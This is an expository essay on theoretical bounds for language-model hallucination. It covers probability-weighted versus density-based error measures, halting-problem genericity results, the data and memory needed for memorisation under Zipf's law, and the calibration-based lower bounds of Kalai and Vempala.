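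Suppose the source is a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and each message records 1,000 tosses. The entropy is about 0.47 bits per toss. If the designer gives codes only to sequences with at most 130 heads, each code can be 558 bits long instead of 1,000. About one message in a thousand has more than 130 heads and therefore has no code, even though the sequences without codes outnumber those with codes by more than 10^130 to 1.

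Nobody judges such a code by the number of messages it can't handle. The rote memoriser works in much the same way, covering only the probable queries. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that infinitely many hallucinations can be negligible in practice, in domains where the errors that information theory treats as negligible cause no trouble.

This is a good argument for measuring failures by probability instead of counting them. It is less helpful in deciding how small the probability has to be, because the developer of a chatbot rarely has a complete description of what users will ask. The designer of a code can often measure the source, for example by counting the symbols in a file, and so work out the failure probability before anyone relies on the code.

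The encoder can also check each message before sending it. If a sequence has 140 heads, the encoder can send all 1,000 tosses uncompressed, with one extra bit at the start of every message to show the format. The average message is then just under 560 bits long, and nothing is lost. If noise damages a message, the receiver can often detect the damage and request the message again. So a failure usually takes a little extra time or space to fix, without any loss of information.

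The rote memoriser shares this advantage, because anyone who gets an empty reply can see that it has failed and look elsewhere. When a chatbot gives a plausible but false birthday, nothing in the reply shows that it has failed, and the people most likely to ask don't know the date. The comparison with Shannon therefore suits the algorithm in the proof better than it suits the systems people use.

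Some errors also do more harm than others, but the hallucination probability counts all errors equally, so a wrong release date for a film counts as much as a wrong drug dose. If no error can cost more than C dollars, the average cost per query is at most C times the hallucination probability, and Theorem 21 shows that this bound can be made arbitrarily small. For example, if the worst error would cost $10 million and the developer wants an average cost below one cent per query, a hallucination probability below one in a billion is enough.

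A small probability of error doesn't guarantee a small average cost unless there is a limit on how much an error can cost. In the worked case above, suppose that an error on input i costs i dollars. Each input i from N onwards then adds 1/(i + 1) dollars to the average cost per query, and these amounts add up to infinity, however large the table is. Real losses don't grow without limit, but the example shows why the probability of an error isn't enough to determine the average cost. The total number of errors also depends on the number of queries. At one error in a million, a service that handles a billion queries a day would give a thousand wrong answers daily.

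Suzuki and colleagues blame persistent hallucinations on the data or the algorithm, so their slides recommend that developers keep improving both. The theorem does show that the diagonal argument can't explain why error rates stay high. But the paper says that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable". If nobody could collect the data a target requires, the resulting errors would still be unavoidable in practice, though for a different reason from the one Xu and colleagues gave.

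## How common the failures are when all inputs are counted

Another way to measure how common failures are is to give every input the same weight, whether or not anyone would ever type it. No probability distribution can do this, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Mathematicians use a limit instead. They put the inputs in a list, work out what share of the first N belongs to a set A, and let N grow:

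density(A) = lim (N → ∞) |A ∩ {1, …, N}| / N.

This limit, if it exists, is the asymptotic density of A. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "generic" if its density is one and "negligible" if its density is zero. A set that is negligible in this sense can still have a high probability.

### The order of the list

The even numbers have density one half in the usual order. If we list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), their density drops to one third, although the list still contains every number exactly once. By choosing the order, we can give any density from 0 to 1 to any infinite set that leaves out infinitely many inputs. A model's failures have density one in every order only if it fails on all but finitely many inputs, as in the proof of Theorem 2.

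Rose and Ullian (1963), in *Approximation of Functions on the Integers*, had in mind practical situations in which a particular sequence of inputs matters. Such a sequence would determine the order in which to count them, but the inputs to a chatbot have no such sequence.

Even when the order is fixed, density and probability can be far apart. Suppose again that users submit input i with probability (1/2)^i:

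| Inputs on which the model fails | Density of the failures | Hallucination probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every number above 20 | 1 | About one in a million |
| The odd numbers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, …) | 0 | About 82% |

Every finite set has density zero, including the set of all questions that people will ever ask a chatbot. A model's failures could therefore have density zero even if it got every one of those questions wrong, or density one even if it got them all right.

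### Programs that run off the tape

The halting problem is the best-studied case. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. But Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that an algorithm can be right about nearly all programs for one common type of Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

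Their machine's tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. A head moves along it one cell at a time, reading and writing 0s and 1s. A program with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and whether to halt or which state to enter next. This gives (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible programs, or 20,736 with two states. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this doesn't count as halting.

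The algorithm runs a program for at most n steps and gives an answer only if the program halts or falls off before repeating a state. As n grows, the share of programs it can decide approaches 100%.

This happens because most programs move the head almost at random at first. When a machine enters a state for the first time, half of the programs consistent with the run so far move left and half move right. A program with enough states probably won't repeat one within any fixed number of steps, so its head follows a random walk during those steps. George Pólya's 1921 work implies that a random walk starting at the edge eventually falls off with probability 1. Half of all programs fall off on their first step. When n is large, about 69% fall off within five steps and 99% within about 6,400.

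So the algorithm succeeds without solving any difficult cases, because nearly every program it decides runs off the tape. A model that replied "doesn't halt" to every question would also fail only on a set of programs of density zero, although that set would be infinite.

This proof doesn't work for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because there is no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open, and *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) still described it as open. On either kind of tape, about 13.5% of programs with many states have no halt instruction, so at least those are easy to decide.

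Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that such results can depend on small details of the definitions. In a language like C++, the great majority of possible files have syntax errors. If these count as programs that do nothing, almost every program is trivial.

A list of all inputs to a chatbot would have a similar problem. With an alphabet of 100 characters, 99% of the strings up to any given length have exactly that length, and almost all long strings are gibberish. If the ground truth accepts "I don't understand" as a reply to gibberish, then a program that always gives this reply has a failure density close to zero, even though it never answers a question.

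### Languages in which the failures don't thin out

In 1974, Nancy Lynch studied testers for the halting problem that may answer "I don't know" but are never wrong. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, recounts that the share of programs on which they abstain depends on how the programs are numbered. Under one of her numberings, that share approaches 100% for every tester, while under another it approaches zero for at least one tester.

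Valmari illustrates the easy case with an invented language, SpaciousC++. If the first half of a file consists of spaces, the computer runs it as an ordinary C++ program; otherwise the program halts at once. Programmers can still write any C++ program in this language by adding spaces, but a tester that only checks for the spaces can decide whether the program halts for almost every file. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", and puts the machines that run off the tape in the same category.

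Lynch ruled out such tricks by requiring the language to be optimal. A language is optimal if programs in any other language can be translated into it by a program that adds at most a fixed number of characters to each. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal because it doubles the length of every C++ program. Lynch proved that for optimal languages, every tester abstains on at least a share c of programs once the length limit is high enough, where c is positive and the same for all testers.

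Bienvenu and colleagues count wrong answers as well as missing ones. They prove that for programs of at most n bits in an optimal language, any algorithm's share of failures stays above some positive level as n grows. The proof uses H_n, the number of these programs that halt. Anyone who knew H_n could run all the programs side by side until H_n had halted, and would then know that the others never would. They could then collect the outputs and find a string that no program of n bits or fewer produces. So H_n can't have a description much shorter than n bits, because that would give a short description of this string.

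If an algorithm fails on a share of at most 2^(−d) of these programs, the number it classifies as halting is within about 2^(n−d) of H_n, and the difference takes only about n − d bits to write down. The algorithm, the number d and this difference together describe H_n, which saves roughly d bits. H_n can't be compressed by much, so d can't exceed some constant. That constant depends on the length of the algorithm, so the proof doesn't rule out long algorithms with very low failure shares.

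However, every algorithm's share of failures also exceeds the same positive level at infinitely many values of n. For some values, the binary digits of n begin with the algorithm's own code. Anyone who knows n then also has the algorithm, so the algorithm's length no longer matters.

At other values of n the share can be very low. For any target above zero, some algorithm's share of failures falls below it at infinitely many values of n. The algorithm stores an estimate of the share of programs that halt, runs all the programs until that share has finished, and answers that the rest never halt. If the target is low enough, the algorithm's share of failures keeps rising and falling, so its failures have no asymptotic density. The lower bounds also hold for algorithms that choose their answers partly at random, as chatbots do.

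All these lower bounds depend on counting "I don't know" as a failure. Lynch's testers never give a wrong answer, so they never hallucinate if abstaining is acceptable.

The bounds also do not contradict the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues. For any fixed n, the uniform distribution over programs of at most n bits is a possible query distribution, and a table of all the answers makes no errors under it. With n = 30, the table has about two billion entries. But the results on the halting problem concern a single algorithm as n grows without limit, and any fixed table eventually covers almost none of the programs.

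A positive share of failures can also be extremely small. Valmari considers programs that take their own text as input. For any tester, some program runs the tester on its input and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester can't be right about that program or any other that behaves identically. If these programs make up a positive share of all long programs, the tester fails on at least that share.

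In *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler calculated how common copies are in BF, a programming language with only eight characters. A loop at the start of a BF program never runs, so adding any loop there makes a copy. Copies of a program with m characters make up at least 8^(−m−2) of the valid programs of each length from m + 2 upwards. If the contrarian program has 100 characters, the guaranteed share of failures is about one in 10^92. Valmari couldn't establish whether copies are common enough in C++ for the argument to work.

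Even within one language, the result can depend on what the program receives as input. Valmari considers languages in which the computer ignores everything after the end of the program, so most long files consist of a short program and a long ignored ending. If the programs run without input, a tester can use a finite table covering the short programs to keep its share of failures below any chosen level at every file size. But if each program takes its own file as input, the ending is part of the input, and there is a positive level that every tester's share of failures reaches at infinitely many sizes.

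### Hard problems with easy instances

Some problems have an algorithm that is always right but takes too long to be practical. Xu and colleagues list several of them as "hallucination-prone", and conclude that answers about mathematics and logic always need scrutiny. One of these problems is satisfiability. Given a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", the task is to say whether some choice of values makes the formula true.

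Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a "yes" answer is quick to check once someone supplies values for the variables, and that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield one for every other problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is right about every formula. A model that runs in polynomial time must therefore fail on infinitely many formulas, because a finite lookup table could correct any finite number of errors.

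This doesn't show that typical formulas are hard. As Köhler and colleagues point out, an algorithm might solve an NP-complete problem in, say, 99.9% of cases and fail only on a few unimportant ones. The trick behind SpaciousC++ gives an extreme example, a problem where the correct answer is "no" unless the first half of the input consists of spaces and the rest is a satisfiable formula. This problem is still NP-complete, because adding spaces to an ordinary formula turns it into an input of this kind, but a program that always outputs "no" fails only on a set of inputs with density zero.

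Easy instances also occur without padding. Suppose random formulas have 100 variables and 1,000 clauses. Each clause lists three randomly chosen variables with a random true-or-false value for each, and is satisfied if at least one variable has its listed value. Any given assignment of values satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, and satisfies all 1,000 with probability about 10^(−58). There are only about 10^30 assignments, so fewer than one formula in 10^27 is satisfiable. A program that replies "not satisfiable" to all of them is almost never wrong. Yet satisfiability is NP-complete even when restricted to formulas with three variables per clause and ten clauses per variable. Formulas that people need to solve, for example to plan a timetable, may be easier or harder than random ones.

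Xu and colleagues also list Presburger arithmetic, which concerns the addition and ordering of whole numbers. Deciding which of its statements are provable takes doubly exponential time, and this result doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. But it too concerns the hardest statements of each length, and many others, such as 2 + 2 = 4, are easy to decide.

Some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Cryptography assumes that some problems are hard on randomly generated instances, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time model also cannot list all strings of length n, another task on the list, for any sufficiently large n. On satisfiability, however, such a model may be right about nearly every formula of each length.

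### Errors per step

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, measure the share of steps at which a generator makes an error. In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary chooses one language from a known collection, without telling the generator which, and reveals that language's strings one at a time so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It makes an error if that string isn't in the language.

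Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced this model in 2024. They proved that for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some generator makes only finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues study larger collections and allow infinitely many errors. They define the hallucination rate as the limit superior of W_t/t, where W_t is the number of errors in the first t steps. This is the highest value that the ratio keeps coming close to, however long the process runs.

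The first example uses an infinite tree in which every branch splits in two. Each fork has a bag of strings. The bag at the first fork has one string, each bag on the next level has two, and each level after that adds one more string per bag. A language consists of all the strings in the bags along one endless path. By Cantor's argument, there are uncountably many paths.

When the adversary shows a string from a bag, the whole bag must belong to the language, so the generator can output another string from it. It has to guess only when the adversary has shown the entire bag. The first 100 bags on a path contain 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 strings. After 5,050 steps, the generator has made at most 100 errors, a rate of about 2%. After 500,500 steps, it has made at most 1,000, or about 0.2%. The number of errors grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the error rate approaches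 zero.

But the adversary can force any generator to make infinitely many errors on this collection. It goes through the bags in order, waits for the generator's guess each time a bag runs out, and then takes a branch that doesn't contain the guess. A generator can still achieve an error rate of zero.

Panigrahi and colleagues construct, for every rate above zero and up to 100%, a collection whose lowest achievable rate is exactly that. For 50%, each bag can hold eleven strings. Three are safe, meaning they belong to every language whose path passes that fork, and each of those languages also includes just one of the other eight. The adversary spends four steps on each bag, showing the three safe strings and then one of the eight that the generator hasn't tried. The generator can be right on two of the four steps, while safe strings remain for it to output, but must be wrong on the other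 two. If each fork has five branches, at least one contains none of the generator's four latest outputs, and the adversary continues along it.

For the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, the adversary can prevent the generator from ever being right. The adversary always shows a number larger than any shown or guessed so far, so it never shows one of the generator's earlier guesses.

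A generator can also have a low error rate but little variety. It can repeat a correct string until the adversary shows it, so most of its distinct strings could be wrong even if most of its steps are right. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a similar hierarchy for generators that can't repeat themselves. In another of their collections, every language contains all the powers of two, so a generator that outputs only those never makes an error. But the adversary can ensure that the correct strings any generator produces have density zero in the language, even if the number of errors allowed is unlimited.

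None of these rates measures the share of user queries that a model gets wrong. The generator receives no questions, and any new string from the language counts as correct, whereas a user wants the answer to a particular question. The lower bounds also require an adversary who adapts the language to the generator's guesses, and the calculation uses no query distribution. Because the rate is a limit, a generator that is wrong at each of its first billion steps can still have a hallucination rate of zero.

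## The data and memory that a small error probability requires

By Theorem 21, enough correct data will bring the hallucination probability below any target. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone could collect that much data, but its proof is explicit enough for us to check in a particular case.

### Queries of ten characters

Suppose queries use only the 26 letters of the English alphabet and the space, and 99.5% of them have at most ten characters, the length of "What is AI". The developer wants a hallucination probability below 1% and accepts a 1% chance that an unlucky training set prevents this. The proof of Theorem 21 showed that more than (2k/ε_H)·ln(k/ε_T) examples are enough, where k is the number of strings within the length limit n.

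Suzuki and colleagues replace k with |Σ|^(n+1), a larger but simpler number, where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. (Some formulas in the paper use the symbol for the set of all strings instead of the one for the alphabet, which would make the answer infinite.) Here |Σ|^(n+1) is 27^11, or about 5.6 × 10^15, and m is about 4.5 × 10^19 examples. If eight billion people each asked 100 questions a day, and someone recorded every question with a correct answer, collecting that many examples would take about 155,000 years.

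Much of that number comes from a loose bound in the proof, which uses 27^11 for the number of strings with ten characters or fewer. The actual count is about 2.1 × 10^14, and using it reduces the total to 1.6 × 10^18.

*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves a bound that further reduces the number of examples needed. A query with probability p is absent from m examples with probability (1 − p)^m, so it adds p(1 − p)^m to the average probability that the next query is new. Common queries add little because they have almost certainly appeared already, and very rare ones because they are seldom asked. A query adds the most when p is about 1/m, and even then it adds less than 1/(em), where e is about 2.718. With k possible queries, the average probability that the next one is new is therefore at most k/(em).

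Long queries account for half of the 1% target. Setting k/(em) to the other half, 0.5%, gives about 1.6 × 10^16 examples, nearly 3,000 times fewer than the original formula gives. The eight billion people would need about 54 years to produce that many. With samples this large, the probability that the next query is new is almost always close to its average, so guarding against an unlucky training set requires almost no additional examples.

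Longer queries soon cancel this improvement. With a limit of 20 characters, the sharper bound gives about 3 × 10^30 examples, which would take the same people hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe. That limit would still exclude a simple question such as "What is the capital of Australia", which has 32 characters.

### Why a cleverer algorithm doesn't help in the worst case

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training algorithm needs far less data than the rote memoriser unless the developer assumes something about language. According to their Theorem 27, for any training algorithm and any number of examples m, there are a ground truth and a query distribution for which the expected hallucination probability is at least one half. For the same ground truth and distribution, at least one training set in three gives a model that fails on at least a quarter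 of queries.

The figure of one half comes from the no-free-lunch argument, in which the training data cover at most half of the adversary's 2m equally likely strings. If the adversary picks each correct answer at random from p possible answers, every algorithm is right about an unseen string with probability 1/p at best. Its average error is therefore at least

(1/2)·(1 − 1/p),

which approaches one half as p grows. Since this is an average over all the ground truths the adversary might pick, at least one of them must be that bad or worse.

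The same argument can give an error above one half. If the adversary uses 100m strings, the data cover at most 1% of them, so the error is close to 99%. Theorem 27 allows this many strings because it doesn't limit the length of queries.

Theorem 29 covers the case where the developer knows a length bound. The adversary can then use only a limited number of short strings, so it can force an error of at least one half only while the training set is small compared with that number. Suzuki and colleagues state the theorem for training sets with as many examples as there are strings, but the no-free-lunch theorem they rely on requires at most half as many. The theorem as stated is false in the ten-character case, because with as many examples as strings, the rote memoriser's expected error is below 40% for every distribution that meets the length bound. The corrected theorem still shows that with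 up to about 10^14 examples, every algorithm is wrong at least half the time for some ground truth and distribution.

The averaging argument also works for any fixed distribution μ. If the correct answers are random and there are enough possible answers, any algorithm is very unlikely to answer correctly a query that is absent from its training data. So for every μ and every algorithm, some ground truth makes the expected error as high as the probability that the next query is new, or arbitrarily close to it. The rote memoriser's expected error never exceeds that probability. A developer who knows nothing about the ground truth therefore can't improve on the memoriser's worst case, and 1.6 × 10^16 examples for ten-character queries is close to the true minimum.

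### How fast a memoriser's error falls

Statisticians call the probability that the next draw is absent from the sample the missing mass. If empty replies count as failures, the missing mass is exactly the rote memoriser's hallucination probability. Its average over training sets of size m is

E = Σ p_j(1 − p_j)^m,

where p_j is the probability of the j-th most common query. A developer who doesn't know these probabilities can estimate the missing mass from the queries that appear exactly once in the data.

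Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, used this formula to study how the error of a learner that also only memorises falls as the amount of data grows. If there are k equally common queries, the error is about e^(−m/k), which falls very quickly once m is larger than k. But some queries are usually more common than others. Under Zipf's law, the j-th most common item has a probability proportional to j^(−a) for some constant a. With a = 2, people ask the tenth most common question one hundredth as often as the most common one.

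After m examples, a memoriser has probably seen every query with a probability well above 1/m. Under Zipf's law these are roughly the first m^(1/a) queries on the list, and the rest have a total probability proportional to m^(−(1 − 1/a)). To find the constant, write p_j = c·j^(−a), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For large m, (1 − p)^m is close to e^(−mp) and the sum is close to an integral:

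E ≈ ∫ c·x^(−a)·e^(−mc·x^(−a)) dx, for x from 0 to infinity.

Substituting u = mc·x^(−a) turns this into

E ≈ (c^(1/a)/a) · Γ(1 − 1/a) · m^(−(1 − 1/a)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a = 2, c is 6/π² and Γ(1/2) is √π, so the error is about 0.69/√m. Hutter's coefficient for this case is 0.886, because the probabilities in that calculation don't add up to 1.

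| Exponent a | Expected error after m examples | Extra data needed to halve the error | Examples needed for a 1% error | Smallest table with a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69/m^0.5 | 4 times as much | About 4,800 | About 60 answers |
| 1.23 | 1.09/m^0.187 | About 41 times as much | About 80 billion | About 280 million answers |
| 1.1 | 1.12/m^0.091 | About 2,000 times as much | About 3 × 10^22 | About 6 × 10^19 answers |

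For a = 1.1, the error is inversely proportional to the eleventh root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many examples. A memoriser with a trillion examples would still fail on about 9% of queries.

Nobody has a precise value of a for the questions people ask chatbots. The middle row uses an exponent that Smith, Shock and colleagues measured for the frequencies of about 65,000 scholarly concepts in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). For words in ordinary text, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) gives an exponent of about 1. An exponent of exactly 1 is impossible for an infinite list, because the probabilities would add up to infinity, but values slightly above 1 are possible and require the most data. Lowering a from 1.23 to 1.1 multiplies the data needed for a 1% error by about 400 billion,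 and that difference in a would be hard to detect in a modest sample of queries.

The power law also applies to people. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers independently derived the same formula for the exponent while studying people doing debugging, assembly and repair work. Like computers, these workers meet common situations early and rare ones late.

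Zipf's law is also an assumption, and without one like it the error can fall arbitrarily slowly. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of targets that shrinks towards zero, some distribution over infinitely many queries keeps the expected missing mass above the target at every sample size. Under one such distribution, for example, a memoriser's expected error is still above 1% after 10^100 examples. Theorem 21 also applies to that distribution, and the error eventually approaches zero.

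### Running out of memory

The last column of the table shows the memory required. Even a developer who knew every correct answer would have to store the 280 million most common ones to reduce the error to 1% with a = 1.23. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds a memory limit to Hutter's learner, so the error depends on both the amount of data and the memory capacity. Once the memory is full, more data can't remove the remaining errors.

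Neural networks can also memorise only a limited number of facts. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that this number is proportional to the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated capacity, it still had not memorised them all after 3,000 passes through the data. For a = 1.1, the best table must store about 1,000 times as many answers to halve its error. If capacity stays proportional to size, a model that relied on memorising would need about 1,000 times as many parameters to do the same.

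Smith and colleagues measured something similar in 38 models by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored every reference for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. Among 16 models of known size, the number of parameters and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. Larger models also recalled more obscure work. The references that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

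The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they used to fit the curve. Their prompt also asked for a list without commentary, which discouraged responses saying that the model had memorised too few references. A model that can search a database of publications doesn't need to memorise them.

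### The memory needed to recognise a false claim

A model short of memory could in principle answer the queries whose answers it has stored and abstain on the rest. But distinguishing between the two also takes memory. The rote memoriser can do it only because it stores every familiar query in full.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the minimum memory for a simplified version of this task. In their version, n facts are chosen at random from a huge set of plausible claims, so no pattern connects them. The model learns which claims are facts. When later shown a claim, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is a fact. Its memory budget is the mutual information between its stored state and the set of facts, which is the number of bits that the state reveals about which claims are facts.

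Their theorem concerns the limit where facts are a vanishingly small share of all plausible claims. The minimum budget per fact is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of scores on facts and the distribution of scores on false claims. This measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the model only accepts or rejects claims, rejecting a share f of the facts and accepting a share q of the false claims, the minimum is

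(1 − f)·log₂((1 − f)/q) + f·log₂(f/(1 − q)) bits per fact.

A model that accepts every fact needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, where q is the share of false claims it also accepts. That is 6.6 bits if it may accept 1% of false claims, and 19.9 bits if it may accept only one in a million. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims it accepts. If the model may also reject half of the facts, 2.3 bits per fact are enough to keep q at 1%.

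A simple scheme shows where the logarithm comes from. It uses a long numbered list of rules, each of which accepts a random 1% of all claims. Each rule has a 1/100^n probability of accepting all n facts, so finding one that does takes a search through about 100^n rules. Writing down that rule's number takes about n·log₂(100) bits, or 6.6 bits per fact. Guo and Li use a similar construction and prove that no other method can use less memory.

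Their more surprising result is about the confidence scores of a model trained with the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty that is especially severe for confident mistakes. Even under this penalty, the scheme that uses the least memory gives the same high score to every fact and to a minority of false claims, and gives all the other false claims a score of zero. With five bits per fact, one false claim in 32 gets the high score. Any confidence threshold that removes these false claims also rejects every fact.

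Guo and Li tested this by training small neural networks to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings. Most other strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the strings the networks were trained to recognise. In the network with one parameter per string, this overlap was clearest when the scores for the strings to be recognised were tightly bunched. The separation between the two sets of scores corresponded to about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

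They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers and, separately, on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, the excess was between 14% and 22%. Pretraining made learning faster but had no measurable effect on the excess, even for ISBNs, whose structure the model may already have known.

These experiments fit the theory well, but their task is fairly different from answering questions. In the theorem, q is the probability of an error on a false claim chosen uniformly at random. Users may instead ask about a few popular falsehoods repeatedly, and a model could store those as exceptions, so q is not the hallucination probability for any particular group of users.

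Guo and Li also say that perfect rejection requires infinite memory, which is true only as the number of plausible claims grows without limit. Storing a set of 10,000 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits per number. At two bits per parameter, close to what their small networks achieved, the set would fill about 160,000 parameters, a tiny part of a modern model.

Guo and Li argue that a model devotes only a small part of its capacity to arbitrary facts. Grammar and reasoning improve its predictions on far more of the training text, so it learns them first, and standard training methods discourage pure memorisation. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in its training data. This result supports the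 view that models memorise rare facts poorly, but doesn't establish that a model with more than enough parameters must do so. Guo and Li suggest training the model further on such facts or giving it a source to look them up in.

### Whether to blame the data or the algorithm

These data and memory requirements matter for Suzuki and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations in practice are due to the data or the algorithm, including its computing time. They are right to rule out the diagonal argument, but their own diagnosis could hardly be false. Some finite table always has an error rate below the target, so any model that misses the target must have had the wrong data or the wrong algorithm. This is as true of a company that trained carelessly on bad data as of one that would have needed 3 × 10^30 examples. Only the first company can fix its problem, because the second could never collect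 enough data.

In other cases the missing data can't exist. If nobody recorded a person's birthday and everyone who knew it has died, no training set can contain the date. Theorem 21 requires an acceptable answer to every question, so the ground truth has to include something like "nobody knows" as an acceptable answer. If only the correct date is acceptable, no training set, however large, can meet the theorem's condition on the training data.

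Suzuki and colleagues write that their huge numbers don't mean that language models need this much data in practice. They made almost no assumptions because they were answering an argument with almost none, but real language has structure that a model can use. In their view, Theorem 29 shows that a theory of why language models succeed has to assume some of this structure, since otherwise no algorithm can beat the rote memoriser. They add that it is hard to find assumptions that are both mathematically convenient and true of language.

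A textbook argument shows how far such an assumption can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose that every query has exactly one acceptable answer and that some program shorter than a million bits computes all of them. The learner picks any program under that length that agrees with all its examples. A program that is wrong on at least 1% of queries agrees with m examples with probability at most 0.99^m, and there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 such programs. By the union bound, about 70 million examples are enough for a 99% chance that the learner's choice is wrong on less than 1% of queries. This number doesn't depend on the length of the queries or on how people distribute their questions. The remaining difficulty is computing time, since nobody can search through 2^1,000,000 programs.

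Rare items can still slow learning under more realistic assumptions. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studied artificial data in which a hierarchy of rules builds complex items from simpler parts, and the frequencies of the parts follow Zipf's law. When a neural network learned to classify these items, its error eventually fell with the same exponent as that of Hutter's memoriser. The hierarchy determined how much data the network needed before this decline began. For next-symbol prediction, however, the frequencies of the parts did not affect the eventual rate of decline.

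Structure also helps more with some questions than with others. A model that learns the rule for addition can answer sums it has never seen, but no short program produces the birthdays of eight billion people. If users ask about all of these birthdays equally often, a model that relies on its training data must have seen nearly 99% of them to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Assumptions about the structure of language would not let it work out the rest.

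## Minimum error rates for calibrated models

A model can't learn a birthday missing from its training data, but it can avoid a wrong answer by saying "I don't know". The argument that no algorithm beats the rote memoriser in the worst case counted that reply as a failure. If abstaining is acceptable, proving a lower bound on the error rate requires a reason the model would guess instead. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found such a reason for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Base models that predict well tend to be calibrated, and calibration forces them to guess.

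### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because it is a likely next word. But a program that writes whole sentences like this by picking likely words will nearly always state something false.

Such facts are arbitrary, meaning that the rest of the training data doesn't show whether they are true. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, follow from a rule. A model that has learned the rule can get new cases right, so there is no statistical reason for it to make mistakes on them.

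The theorem assumes conditions that favor the model. The n training documents are independent draws from the true distribution. Each is true and states at most one fact, and the facts don't change afterwards. The model only writes documents and isn't asked questions. Its hallucination rate is the probability that a document it writes states a falsehood.

In this theorem, the training documents come from the true distribution, so Suzuki and colleagues are wrong to describe it as a result about mismatched distributions. The only mismatch is between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and a larger mismatch weakens the lower bound.

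The theorem also needs two assumptions about the facts. The first is that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The second is that, once the training data is fixed, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in a new document. Kalai and Vempala call this second assumption regularity and prove weaker bounds for cases where it holds only approximately.

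### What calibration requires

A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily a good one, since someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala extend calibration to language models. They group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. The model is calibrated if it gives each statement the average of the true probabilities in its group. Its miscalibration, Mis, is the distance between the model's distribution and the distribution formed by these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

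The definition of calibration here applies to statements rather than individual words. Older models that chose each word based on the previous two were naturally calibrated word by word, but hallucination wasn't much of a problem for them because they mostly wrote gibberish.

Suppose 20% of new documents state facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Since the training data doesn't show which of these are true, the model spreads this probability over both true and false ones. If there are a million falsehoods for every truth, nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

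The developer can't observe that 20% directly, because it is a missing mass, but can estimate it from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. A fact with probability p appears exactly once among n examples with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over facts and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). The expected missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)^n, which is smaller by at most 1/n.

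Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear once monofacts, and write MF for their number divided by n. Their bound states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6·ln(6/γ)/n),

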